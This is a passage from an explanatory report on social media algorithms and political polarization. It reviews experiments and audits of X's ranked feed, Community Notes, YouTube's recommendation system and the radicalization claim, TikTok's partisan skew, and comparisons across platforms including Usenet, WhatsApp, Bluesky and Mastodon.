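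The participants rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Engagement therefore seems to be a poor guide to what people want to read about politics, though it works a little better for everything else.

Milli and colleagues then built each person a feed of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own party but about as many on the other party. Asking users what they want would therefore make the feed more pleasant without making it fairer to their opponents. Choosing the less hostile tweet whenever a reader rated two equally partly solved this problem. A platform with thousands of candidate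 posts, rather than twenty, might also find more that are both civil and from the other side.

The audit measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. A later experiment supports the audit's account of which posts engagement ranking selects. Researchers recruited 2,000 American partisans who used Bluesky, a service similar to Twitter that lets outsiders build their own feeds (Northwestern University, 2026). Over eight weeks around the 2024 election, feeds ranked by engagement contained more moral outrage and political content, and gave users a less accurate sense of social norms. Chronological feeds and a ranked feed designed to show more varied views were less contentious, and users still enjoyed them.

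### Switching the ranked feed on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether such a feed changes people's politics. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users of X. Of these users, 76 percent were on the ranked feed, the default, and 24 percent had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid everyone to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample had 4,965 people. Among the minority who let the researchers check, 89 percent were using their assigned feed.

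Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about 55th place out of 100. About 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime, and were less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

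For the 3,759 people who began on the ranked feed, switching it off changed the same measure by 0.017 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change in either direction.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed shows posts from accounts a user does not follow, and some people who switched to it began following conservative activists they found there. Posts from those activists then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. That estimate comes from the small group who ran the researchers' browser extension.

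A made-up example shows why this makes switch-off tests misleading. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts in a user's chronological feed come from political activists. Moving to the ranked feed adds 3 activist posts from accounts the user does not follow. The user also starts following some activists, whose posts add another 6, for a total of 19. Switching the ranking off removes only the 3, leaving 16. An experiment that compared people before and after the switch-off would find a change of 3, although the ranked feed had caused a change of 9. If the 6 lasting posts have most of the influence, the experiment might find no effect on opinions.

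This may be why the 2020 experiment with a chronological feed on Facebook found no change in attitudes, but nobody has tested the effect of switching the ranked feed on there. It also doesn't support the claim that ranking raised affective polarization, since switching the ranked feed on did not raise it on X.

People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to ranking. These users were older and more educated than the others. The researchers found the same results after adjusting for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits such as a desire for control. Many of these users had probably seen the ranked feed before, because it had been the default since 2016 and they had to opt out of it. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of returning to a ranked feed, which could be smaller than the effect of someone's first months with one.

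Outside experts praised the study's design but warned against generalizing from its findings. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Ramón Salaverría notes that seven weeks cannot reveal the effects of years of use, and that other networks may influence people differently. Celia Díaz Catalán adds that the study covered only frequent users and that X keeps changing its system. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

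### Whether the owner mattered

The experiment took place more than six months after Musk bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Trump, which raises the question of whether the rightward shift was deliberate. Conservative posts made up a larger share of political content in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, both for Democrats (9.3 percent against 5.4) and for Republicans and independents (54.2 against 52.4). Posts by news organizations fell from 27 percent of the feed to 11, while posts by political activists rose from 22 percent to 27. Roland Hodler, one of the researchers, said in the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) that it was "shocking" to see activists' simplistic statements promoted over good journalism.

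None of this proves that anyone intended the result. Huszár and colleagues had found a tilt to the right under the previous owners. Walter Quattrociocchi, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the system promoted whatever drew reactions, and that in 2023 the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. On this view, the same system could push users to the left in another country or year. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, published in 2023, found that ranking boosted tweets from far-left friends by about 22 percent for far-left users, so the system also responded to each user's existing politics.

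But engagement ranking does not rule out a role for the owner, who can change the weights or add other rules at any time. Gauthier and colleagues say that their results depend on the platform's owner and period. Separating the two explanations would require running the same experiment under both owners, which is no longer possible. The 2023 results also do not show how the feed worked after Musk openly took a side.

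### Lowering and raising hostile posts

Switching the whole feed changes many things at once, so Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked only one kind of post in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they recruited 1,256 American partisans whose feeds contained at least some politics. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which flagged any political post containing at least four of eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Before the experiment changed the feeds, about one post in ten met this standard.

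After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, and the feed changes lasted a week. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people rate the opposing party 2.1 points warmer on the feeling thermometer, while seeing more made them rate it 2.5 points colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. While people were using the feed, anger and sadness fell among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose among those who saw more, but the researchers could not detect these effects in the survey afterwards.

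Removing about 91 percent of the hostile posts warmed people by roughly as much as adding 23 percent cooled them. The added posts agreed with the reader's own politics, which may have made them more persuasive. But the plausible range for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true sizes of the two effects could be very different.

Whether a calmer feed would hurt X's business is also uncertain. The 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though the differences mostly pointed towards less activity in the calmer feed. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that users spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. The preprint also found that political posts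 drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking may therefore promote hostility partly by promoting politics in general.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested milder changes for longer. Stray and colleagues altered volunteers' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X using five different rankings. A panel of experts chose three of them through a competition, and the researchers chose the other two. Of the 9,386 people in the sample, 2,729 kept their ordinary feeds.

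| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Bridging, less toxicity | The same, but also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
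| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Added news | Inserted stories from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, but only two were statistically significant individually. Moving compassionate posts up clearly reduced polarization only when the ranking also moved insults down, though the difference between those two versions could be due to chance. Participants became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own, and their general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Their knowledge of the news did not improve, even when their feed contained more news.

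Across the five rankings, daily use fell by 0.2 minutes on Reddit and also fell on Facebook, but it rose on X. The exception on X was the diverse-approval ranking, which significantly reduced time on the site. X's own ranked feed evidently did not keep these users on the site longest, so a platform's engagement system can be both contentious and bad at keeping people on the site.

The extension changed the volunteers' feeds on computers but not on phones, where most people use social media, and this probably made the effects smaller. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but the final survey before the January 2025 inauguration had 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that the people who left differed from those who stayed.

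### How large these effects are

Researchers often convert such effects into years of the American rise in polarization, which makes small numbers easier to grasp.

| Experiment | Length of the change | Effect | Years of the US trend, by the researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking on | 7 weeks | No change in affective polarization | None |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 1 week | Opposing party rated 2.1 points warmer | 3 |
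| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 1 week | Opposing party rated 2.5 points colder | 3.6 |
| Stray and colleagues, five rankings combined | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties' ratings 1.5 points smaller | About 2.5 |

The number of years depends heavily on the measure used. Americans' average rating of the opposing party fell by 22 points between 1978 and 2024, or about 0.5 a year, and at that rate the 2.1 points in Piccardi's experiment equal more than four years of change. The 2.5-year figure for Stray and colleagues comes from the thermometer gap. Their broader index gives only 1.3 years, if compared with the yearly rise of 0.021 standard deviations that Allcott and colleagues cite.

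These experiments do not show that social media caused the rise, though the comparison can suggest it. Ratings of the other party began falling decades before Twitter existed. Belén Laspra, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, cites a Pew estimate that 21 percent of American adults use X. If all of them became 2.1 points warmer towards the other party and nobody else changed, the national average would rise by about 0.44 points, less than one year of the trend. Laspra also says that journalists and politicians use X heavily and bring its arguments into other media, so it may influence people who never open it. None of the experiments could measure that indirect influence.

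No one knows how long the effects last, either. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended, and Stray and colleagues kept changing feeds until the end of theirs. In a commentary on the Piccardi experiment, quoted by EurekAlert!, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that one study cannot settle how social media affects political attitudes and that findings about Twitter four years ago may not apply to X today. They recommend continuing to experiment with methods that do not need a platform's permission. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that platforms rarely cooperate with such research and can make its findings obsolete by later changing their systems.

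### Community Notes and cross-party approval

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write short corrections or explanations under misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Until 28 February 2022, a note appeared if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. But volunteers tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics and reject others, so a large group from one side could decide which notes appeared. Twitter then adopted a bridging algorithm, which favors notes that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful.

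The system infers each rater's position from past ratings, without asking about politics, and predicts each rating like this:

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the average rating is 0.5, no rater is unusually lenient, and each rater has a position of either +1 or −1. If both camps approve of a note, the formula gives it a helpfulness of 0.5 and a position of 0. If only the +1 camp approves, the formula gives the note a helpfulness of 0 and a position of 0.5, which predicts a rating of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from that camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the other. If 90 of 100 raters belong to the +1 camp, the one-sided note has 90 percent approval, which would have passed the old threshold of 84 percent. It fails under the new rule, which requires a helpfulness of at least 0.40, while the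 note that both camps like passes.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. A score for how neatly contributors' ratings split them into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, and it also fell among people who took part in both periods. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 percent. Volunteers must rate other people's notes accurately before they can write their own, and it is easier to spot a flaw in a bad note than to check the sources of a good one, which may explain the increase.

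People who independently judged 160 of the notes gave the later ones higher scores on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The study also has no control group, and the number of contributors was growing, so other changes may partly explain the results. It measures how volunteers rated one another, not whether readers became less hostile.

The requirement for agreement also limits how many notes appear and how soon. Only about 13 percent of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one, and it appears on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the remaining reposts keep halving at that rate, about 95 percent have happened by the time an average note appears. Posts with a displayed note do get fewer reposts, and their authors are more likely to delete them, but most misleading posts get a note late or not at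 all. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on the system's use across languages, describes another criticism, that the rule may leave out claims that anyone can check but that the two sides still dispute. Those include many of the political falsehoods that most need correcting.

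## YouTube: video recommendation and the radicalization claim

On X, a post often reaches strangers because other users repost it. YouTube's software instead picks videos for each viewer from billions, and the company says it does not use people's social networks to do so. YouTube therefore has little virality, but it does rank by engagement and rely on advertising, which makes it roughly the reverse of WhatsApp. Its critics say its recommendations turn ordinary viewers into extremists, a more specific accusation than those made against Facebook or X.

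### From clicks to watch time

YouTube's recommendations appear mainly on its homepage and in the "Up next" panel beside a video. According to a 2021 YouTube post, the site simply promoted the most popular videos in 2008, and most people arrived through searches or links from other sites. The later system compares each person's viewing with that of similar people. If many tennis fans also watch jazz, it may recommend jazz to a tennis fan who has never played a jazz video.

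Until 2012 YouTube favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and pictures. That year it began to favour viewing time, first in suggested videos and then in search. For example, 20 of every 100 people offered a clip with a misleading picture might click on it and watch for one minute on average, while 8 of 100 might click on a documentary and watch for 15 minutes. The clip would rank higher by clicks, 20 to 8, but the documentary would rank higher by viewing time, 120 minutes to 20. The real system also counted the videos a person watched afterwards. Views fell by 20 percent immediately after the change, but total viewing time rose, and YouTube told video makers that more viewing time would bring them more revenue.

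YouTube kept changing the goal of its recommendation system. According to Fortune (2019), it changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it estimated from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2021 it was asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and using a model to predict how everyone else would rate them.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Its examples were videos promoting phony miracle cures, claiming the earth is flat or giving false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. Human evaluators rate a sample of videos, and software trained on their ratings scores the rest. People can still find borderline videos by searching or subscribing. By December, Americans were spending 70 percent less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not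 subscribe to, according to a company figure reported by the trade site Tubefilter (2019).

YouTube denies profiting from such material, saying that many advertisers refuse to appear beside it. It also says that when it demoted sensational tabloid videos, viewing time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. Both claims come from the company, but the second resembles the results on Facebook and X, where ranking for engagement did not always keep people on the site longest.

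### The claim as a chain

The best-known version of the claim that YouTube radicalizes viewers came from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci in the *New York Times* in March 2018. Tufekci described how YouTube recommended white supremacist rants after videos of Donald Trump's rallies, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging. YouTube, Tufekci wrote, might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century." Reporters profiled people such as Caleb Cain, who said the videos he watched there had drawn him into far-right politics. It was plausible that recommendations could have this effect, since YouTube itself attributed 70 percent of viewing time to them, as Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) note in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*.

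The radicalization claim is true only if the recommender offers a person more extreme videos than they already watch, the person watches them, and their views then change. Researchers call this escalation a "rabbit hole". It differs from a "filter bubble", in which the recommender offers more of the same.

### What the recommender offered

The earliest evidence fits a filter bubble. In *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble*, O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues (2013) found that someone who opened an extreme-right video was highly likely to be recommended more extreme-right material. That person had already found the first video, so the finding does not show that YouTube led moderate viewers to extreme videos.

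In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) tested whether viewers move toward more extreme channels. They sorted political channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and intelligence. The "Alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the "Alt-right" openly promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate. Between May and July 2019, the researchers collected more than two million recommendations and simulated a viewer who followed five at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the viewer reached an Alt-right channel about 4 percent of the time by following recommended channels, but only about 0.05 percent of the time by following recommended videos.

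The simulation had no viewing history, so it left out personalization. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that audits of this kind underestimate the problem. That study instead used 100,000 automated accounts, which first watched videos so that YouTube would infer a political preference. The right-wing accounts received ideologically extreme recommendations, according to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). But the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed successive recommendations.

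An extreme recommendation may still be milder than what the viewer would have chosen. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested this with the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them consumers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then played the next 60 videos the person had watched, while the other three followed recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the top one. On average, these three ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

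The researchers also had accounts switch from far-right videos to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the panel beside the video within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage. The comparison shows that the real people picked more partisan videos than a passive viewer would have received. It doesn't show what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing, because they had also been choosing partly from recommendations.

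### What viewers watched

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found the strongest evidence that people do move towards extreme channels. They traced commenters across 349 channels, using more than 72 million comments. Of the people who in 2017 had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos and could still be traced, about 12 percent, or more than 60,000 people, went on to comment on Alt-right videos. About 5 percent of those who had commented only on large media channels did the same. Roughly 40 percent of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the two milder communities.

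The movement was real, but the comments do not show what caused it. Commenters might have reached a video through a recommendation, a link from another site or a friend's advice, and some may have been hostile to it.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. People reached far-right videos from other websites 41 percent of the time, from another YouTube video 36 percent of the time and from the homepage 8 percent of the time. Recommendations could therefore account for up to about 44 percent of these views, although the figures are uncertain because some people kept several tabs open. Far-right videos were no more common late in a session than early in one, and viewers of far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read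 far-right websites. Both findings suggest that people already had these tastes when they came to YouTube. But 80 percent of sessions consisted of a single video, so a gradual change over months would not show up within sessions. Far-right channels' share of all viewing time also grew, from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019, while their audience shrank slightly.

Chen and colleagues used a browser extension to record what YouTube recommended to 1,181 Americans, and what they watched, between July and December 2020. They sorted the political channels into "alternative" ones, such as Joe Rogan's, and "extremist" ones, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. Only 6 percent of participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on them. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent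 of the views of these videos. Participants who had expressed more hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier spent more time on both kinds of channel.

The researchers then counted "rabbit holes," cases in which a person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, moved to a more extreme kind of channel by doing so, and did not subscribe to that channel or any other of its kind. This happened in 0.01 percent of video visits and to 3 percent of participants, and 1 percent of participants reached an extremist channel this way. If those rates held among the more than 250 million Americans who use YouTube, 7.5 million people would have followed such a path and 2.5 million would have reached an extremist channel. Watching one such video does not amount to radicalization, but the numbers are large enough to matter if even a few viewers keep watching these channels.

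Earlier recommendations may also have led people to subscribe. In the X experiment, people followed activists whom the ranked feed had shown them, and kept seeing their posts afterwards. A YouTube viewer who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would appear in Chen and colleagues' data as someone who had sought it out. The hostile attitudes could also have come from earlier recommendations, because the earlier survey took place in late 2018, when some participants had already used YouTube for years.

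### Whether views changed

To test the effect on opinion, Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos. For half of the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the others, the four were evenly split between the two sides. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

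The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations, and conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 points less often than conservatives with balanced recommendations. Their opinions hardly changed. Among people with firm views, the only significant shift was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, among conservatives in one of the three experiments, equivalent to about 12 percent of them moving one step on each five-point question. In the same experiment, moderates whose first video was conservative moved by 0.05. The recommendations had no consistent effect on affective polarization or trust in the media.

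The fourth experiment directly tested the rabbit hole claim. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation made no difference. Moderates did respond modestly to whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the method could detect persuasion.

These results are evidence against the idea that a recommender quickly radicalizes large numbers of people on ordinary policy questions. They are much weaker evidence against slow change or change in a small group. Liu and colleagues avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, the subjects that had worried critics most, for ethical reasons. People also tend to hold firmer opinions on gun control than on a conspiracy theory they have just discovered.

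### The period nobody can test

YouTube announced its change ten months after Tufekci's article, and most of the careful studies came later. The table shows what each team could observe.

| Study | Viewers' behaviour | YouTube's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| O'Callaghan and colleagues | None | 2013 or earlier |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Comments up to 2018 | May to July 2019, without personalization |
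| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing records | 2016 to 2019 | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 2020 | 2020 |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, automated accounts | Histories from 2021 and 2022 | After the 2019 change |

None of these studies recorded both the recommendations and real viewers' responses before January 2019, the period the accusation was about. Outsiders cannot run the old system again. They could have compared countries with and without the change only until March 2021, by which time YouTube had extended it to every market. The company's own figure suggests that the critics had a point. If viewing of recommended borderline videos fell by 70 percent, it had been more than three times as high before. But borderline videos include flat-earth claims and miracle cures, so the figure does not measure political extremism, and no outside researcher has checked it.

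### TikTok

YouTube viewers choose which video to open unless they use autoplay or the short-video feed. TikTok plays one video after another, and viewers influence the selection only indirectly, for example by liking or sharing. This removes much of the choice that kept most of Chen and colleagues' participants away from extreme channels. Thirty-nine percent of Americans under 30 regularly get news from TikTok, according to *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025).

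Ibrahim and colleagues ran automated TikTok accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever the app recommended. The researchers kept the 323 successful runs out of 567, which covered about 394,000 video views between 30 April and 11 November 2024. Three language models classified the videos by majority vote.

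Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8 percent more material that matched their politics than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more material from the opposing side. The pattern held in all three states and came mostly from videos that attacked a party rather than praised one. It persisted after the researchers accounted for likes, views, comments, shares and follower numbers, so the greater popularity of Republican videos does not seem to explain it.

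This is good evidence of a skew in what TikTok offered, though only 23 percent of the distinct videos had the English transcripts needed for classification. A sample of the others had a similar partisan mix. It is not evidence that anyone at the company intended the skew. Twitter's ranked feed had also favoured the right, under different owners. The study used automated accounts, so the effect on voters is unknown. The fixed sequences in Liu and colleagues' fourth experiment, which come closest to TikTok's format, had little effect on opinion, but that experiment lasted only one sitting. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue until after the inauguration in January 2025, but had to stop when TikTok improved its detection of automated accounts.

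### Why the warnings ran ahead of the evidence

People who made confident claims in 2018 had a believable mechanism and striking personal stories, but neither showed how common radicalization was. YouTube has about two billion users. If its recommendations radicalized one in 100,000 of them, that would be 20,000 people, far more than journalists could profile. Like the mob attackers in India, they would still be too rare for an experiment to detect, so the stories and the null results could both be accurate.

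A claim with several steps is also less likely to be true than any single step. Someone who thought each of the three steps was 80 percent likely, given the steps before it, should have given all three together about a 51 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Many readers probably judged the first step, which they could check by opening YouTube, and were then just as confident in the other two.

The later findings do not prove that Tufekci's warning was wrong when she gave it. YouTube changed the recommender after months of public criticism, and a warning that leads a company to fix a problem will look exaggerated to anyone who measures the problem afterwards. The claim would have been easier to judge if critics had predicted a specific number, such as the share of viewers who would reach an extremist channel through recommendations within six months without already subscribing to one. Among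 American desktop users in late 2020, that share was about 1 percent.

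## Which features went with harm across the cases

Measured harm was modest on YouTube, which had both ranking and advertising, while deadly rumours spread on WhatsApp, which had neither. The table compares all six cases.

| Case | Scale | Engagement ranking | Advertising | One-click sharing | Shared rules or moderation | Outcome and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet | Millions | No | Hardly any | No | Custom, site administrators, some moderated groups | No measurable harm, but too few readers for a national effect to show |
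| Chain email and WhatsApp | 500 million WhatsApp users in India alone | No | Beside some email inboxes, not in chats | Yes on WhatsApp, slower by email | Very little, apart from forwarding caps since 2018 | Rumours and mob killings in India: good evidence of a link, weak evidence on how many deaths the app caused |
| Wikipedia | Among the ten most visited sites | No | No | No | Strong in large editions | Little sign of harm in large editions, though no study of readers; well-documented capture of the Croatian edition |
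| Facebook | Over a billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Company moderators, very few of them for Burmese | Attacks in Germany: fairly good evidence. Myanmar: good evidence of incitement, weak on its effect. American attitudes: strong evidence of little change within months |
| Twitter and X | About a fifth of American adults | Since 2016 | Yes | Since 2009 | Company rules, Community Notes | Small effects on hostility and opinion, each from one or two good experiments |
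| YouTube | About two billion | Yes | Yes | Little | Company rules, demotion of borderline videos since 2019 | Few viewers led to extremist channels in 2020: fairly good evidence. Before 2019: almost none |

Six cases are too few to estimate statistically what each feature does. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers at most six of them. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube have both ranking and advertising, while the other three have no ranking and little or no advertising, so no calculation on these cases could separate the effects of the two features. The cases are also not a random sample, since researchers pay most attention to a platform after something has gone wrong.

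A few cases can still disprove a general claim. A feature is necessary for harm if harm never happens without it, and sufficient if harm always follows from it, so one well-documented exception disproves a claim of either kind.

### Exceptions to each feature

WhatsApp harmed politics without engagement ranking or advertising, so neither is necessary for harm. One-click sharing isn't necessary either, because Croatian Wikipedia published far-right falsehoods for about a decade, and people could read them without anyone forwarding them.

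A harmful rumour may not need a large platform to start. In December 2016 a man took an assault rifle into a Washington pizza restaurant to free child slaves he wrongly believed were held there. Karpf's *The Internet and Engaged Citizenship* traces the rumour to internet forums whose users had searched the hacked emails of Hillary Clinton's campaign chair. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board without engagement ranking or followers. But the rumour also spread on much larger platforms, so the case is little evidence of what a small forum can do alone.

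Scale, ranking and advertising together are probably not sufficient for serious harm, and the subject people come to discuss seems to matter a great deal. LinkedIn and Pinterest both have hundreds of millions of users, recommend posts by predicted engagement and sell advertising, yet neither has a record of political rumours or violence comparable to Facebook's. LinkedIn's users write under their own names in front of employers and colleagues, which also restrained Usenet's early users. Pinterest's users mostly collect pictures of things like recipes and furniture. Researchers have studied the politics of both sites very little, so a small effect on partisan hostility could have gone unnoticed, though killings like those in India would not have.

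One-click sharing is not enough to cause violence, since Germans and Spaniards use WhatsApp heavily without a wave of mob attacks. A platform can also lack central moderation without causing measurable harm, as Usenet did.

### Bluesky and Mastodon

Two newer networks resemble Twitter without its main ranked feed, which makes them a closer comparison than Usenet. Bluesky has a repost button but no engagement ranking across the whole service, according to *Elite Proxies, Algorithmic Bottlenecks, and Multi-Platform Information Cascades* (2026). Users read posts chronologically or choose feeds that other people designed. Mastodon has thousands of separate servers, each with its own moderators. Three of its four feeds are chronological, and the fourth sorts posts by how fast they are gaining attention, according to *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025).

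For *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025), Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues collected all activity on Bluesky from December 2024 to May 2025. About 13 percent of the posts they classified were political. For ten political topics, they measured how much users kept to their own side when reposting, on a scale where 1 means complete separation. The score was 0.95 for Israel and Palestine, 0.90 for Russia and Ukraine and 0.74 for the Trump administration.

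One side was almost absent from the network, although those scores suggest bitter division. A language model classed 82 percent of the users who discussed the Trump administration as opponents and 1 percent as supporters. The researchers only spot-checked these labels, but only enormous errors could hide a second camp. The researchers suggest that the division may now run between platforms, with each attracting people who already agree. If so, a study of any single platform could find little conflict while the country became more hostile. Gab, a small network that the far right dominates, and Truth Social, which Donald Trump founded, are also insular, according to *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026).

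The evidence on Mastodon is weaker. Kamburugamuwa and Scrivner (2026), in *Analyzing Toxic Behavior and Its Impact on the Mastodon Community*, scored posts from three days in May 2025 for toxicity and found low averages on nearly every server. But they give two different averages for the most toxic server, 0.214 and 0.175, and the post count in their text does not match the one in their table.

Both networks are also small. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) cites a Reuters Institute finding that Threads, Bluesky and Mastodon each reach 2 percent of people or fewer for news. Like Usenet, they could harm their users without changing a national average. The 2024 experiment that found more moral outrage in engagement-ranked feeds on Bluesky is better evidence about ranking. All its participants used the same network, so the kind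 of person who joins Bluesky cannot explain the difference.

### Rudeness from Usenet to Twitter

If ranking and advertising had made people ruder, comments should have become ruder after platforms adopted them. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, tested this with about 500 million comments posted on eight platforms over 34 years. A program scored each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion, and the researchers counted comments scoring above 0.6 as toxic.

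| Platform | Toxic comments, by topic (percent) |
|---|---|
| Usenet | 5 to 9 |
| Facebook | 4 to 6 |
| YouTube | 4 to 7 |
| Twitter | 7 to 8 |
| Reddit | 1 to 9 |
| Telegram | 2 to 12 |
| Gab | 13 |
| Voat | 10 to 19 |

Usenet was about as rude as Facebook and Twitter, so people can be rude online without an algorithm. Longer conversations were more toxic on almost every platform, and where researchers could measure it, so were conversations between people with more varied politics. Some rudeness therefore comes with arguments between opponents, which Usenet's political regulars sought out.

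But the study measured the share of comments that were rude, and how many rude comments people see also depends on the total number of comments. The Usenet politics sample contains about 213,000 toxic comments from more than 13 years, and the Facebook news sample about 22 million from seven. The researchers chose the samples, so this hundredfold difference is not an estimate of growth, but it illustrates how a steady share can still mean far more rude comments. In Links I Would Gchat You's *Actually, the internet's always been this bad*, Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, also warned that moderation and platform design affect how visible toxic comments are. A ranking system can put the rudest 7 percent at the top of the page without changing the total. Toxicity is also a poor measure of political harm, since a false rumour about kidnappers can be polite.

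Differences within a platform were often larger than differences between platforms. On Reddit, 1 percent of comments were toxic in the science forum, which has more than 1,000 volunteer moderators, compared with 9 percent in the news forum. On Telegram, a messaging app with public channels and one-click forwarding, the share was 2 percent in news channels and 12 percent in conspiracy channels. The channels had the same design, so their subjects, owners and followers probably explain most of the gap. However, the researchers studied only 14 channels, which they picked by hand, and did not measure what Telegram's users came to believe.

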